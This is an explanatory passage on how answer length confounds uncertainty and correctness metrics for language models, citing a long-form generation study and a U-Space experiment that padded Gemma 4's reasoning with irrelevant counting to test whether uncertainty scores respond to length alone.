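Length may also make later errors more likely. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines how correctness changes as an answer grows. Because earlier mistakes can lead to later ones, the researchers adjusted for how much of the answer was correct so far. The estimated long-run drop in correctness shrank only from 0.50 to 0.43, which suggests that accumulated mistakes don't explain most of it. The adjustment doesn't rule out other causes, such as answers that start with the easy parts.

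Whether to hold length fixed depends on the purpose. To show that a detector finds something beyond length, a developer needs to compare answers within length bands, whereas a team deciding which answers to check needs the AUROC on all answers. Comparing within bands can also mislead if length is a symptom of failure, just as comparing babies of equal birthweight can hide the harm of smoking.

An experiment can avoid the dilemma by changing length without changing the failure. *U-Space* describes one that used 24 short factual questions. Gemma 4 first answered each question without reasoning. The researchers then inserted longer and longer stretches of irrelevant counting where the reasoning would go and kept the answer the same. The answer's correctness did not change, so a metric that measures only correctness should not have changed either.

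Two kinds of uncertainty score moved in opposite directions because they combine the uncertainty of individual tokens differently. A third method, which asks the model how likely its answer is to be true, stayed stable but needed an extra run of the model each time. Tests like this can show whether a score responds to length itself. They leave the natural link between length and failure intact, so the metric can still use it.
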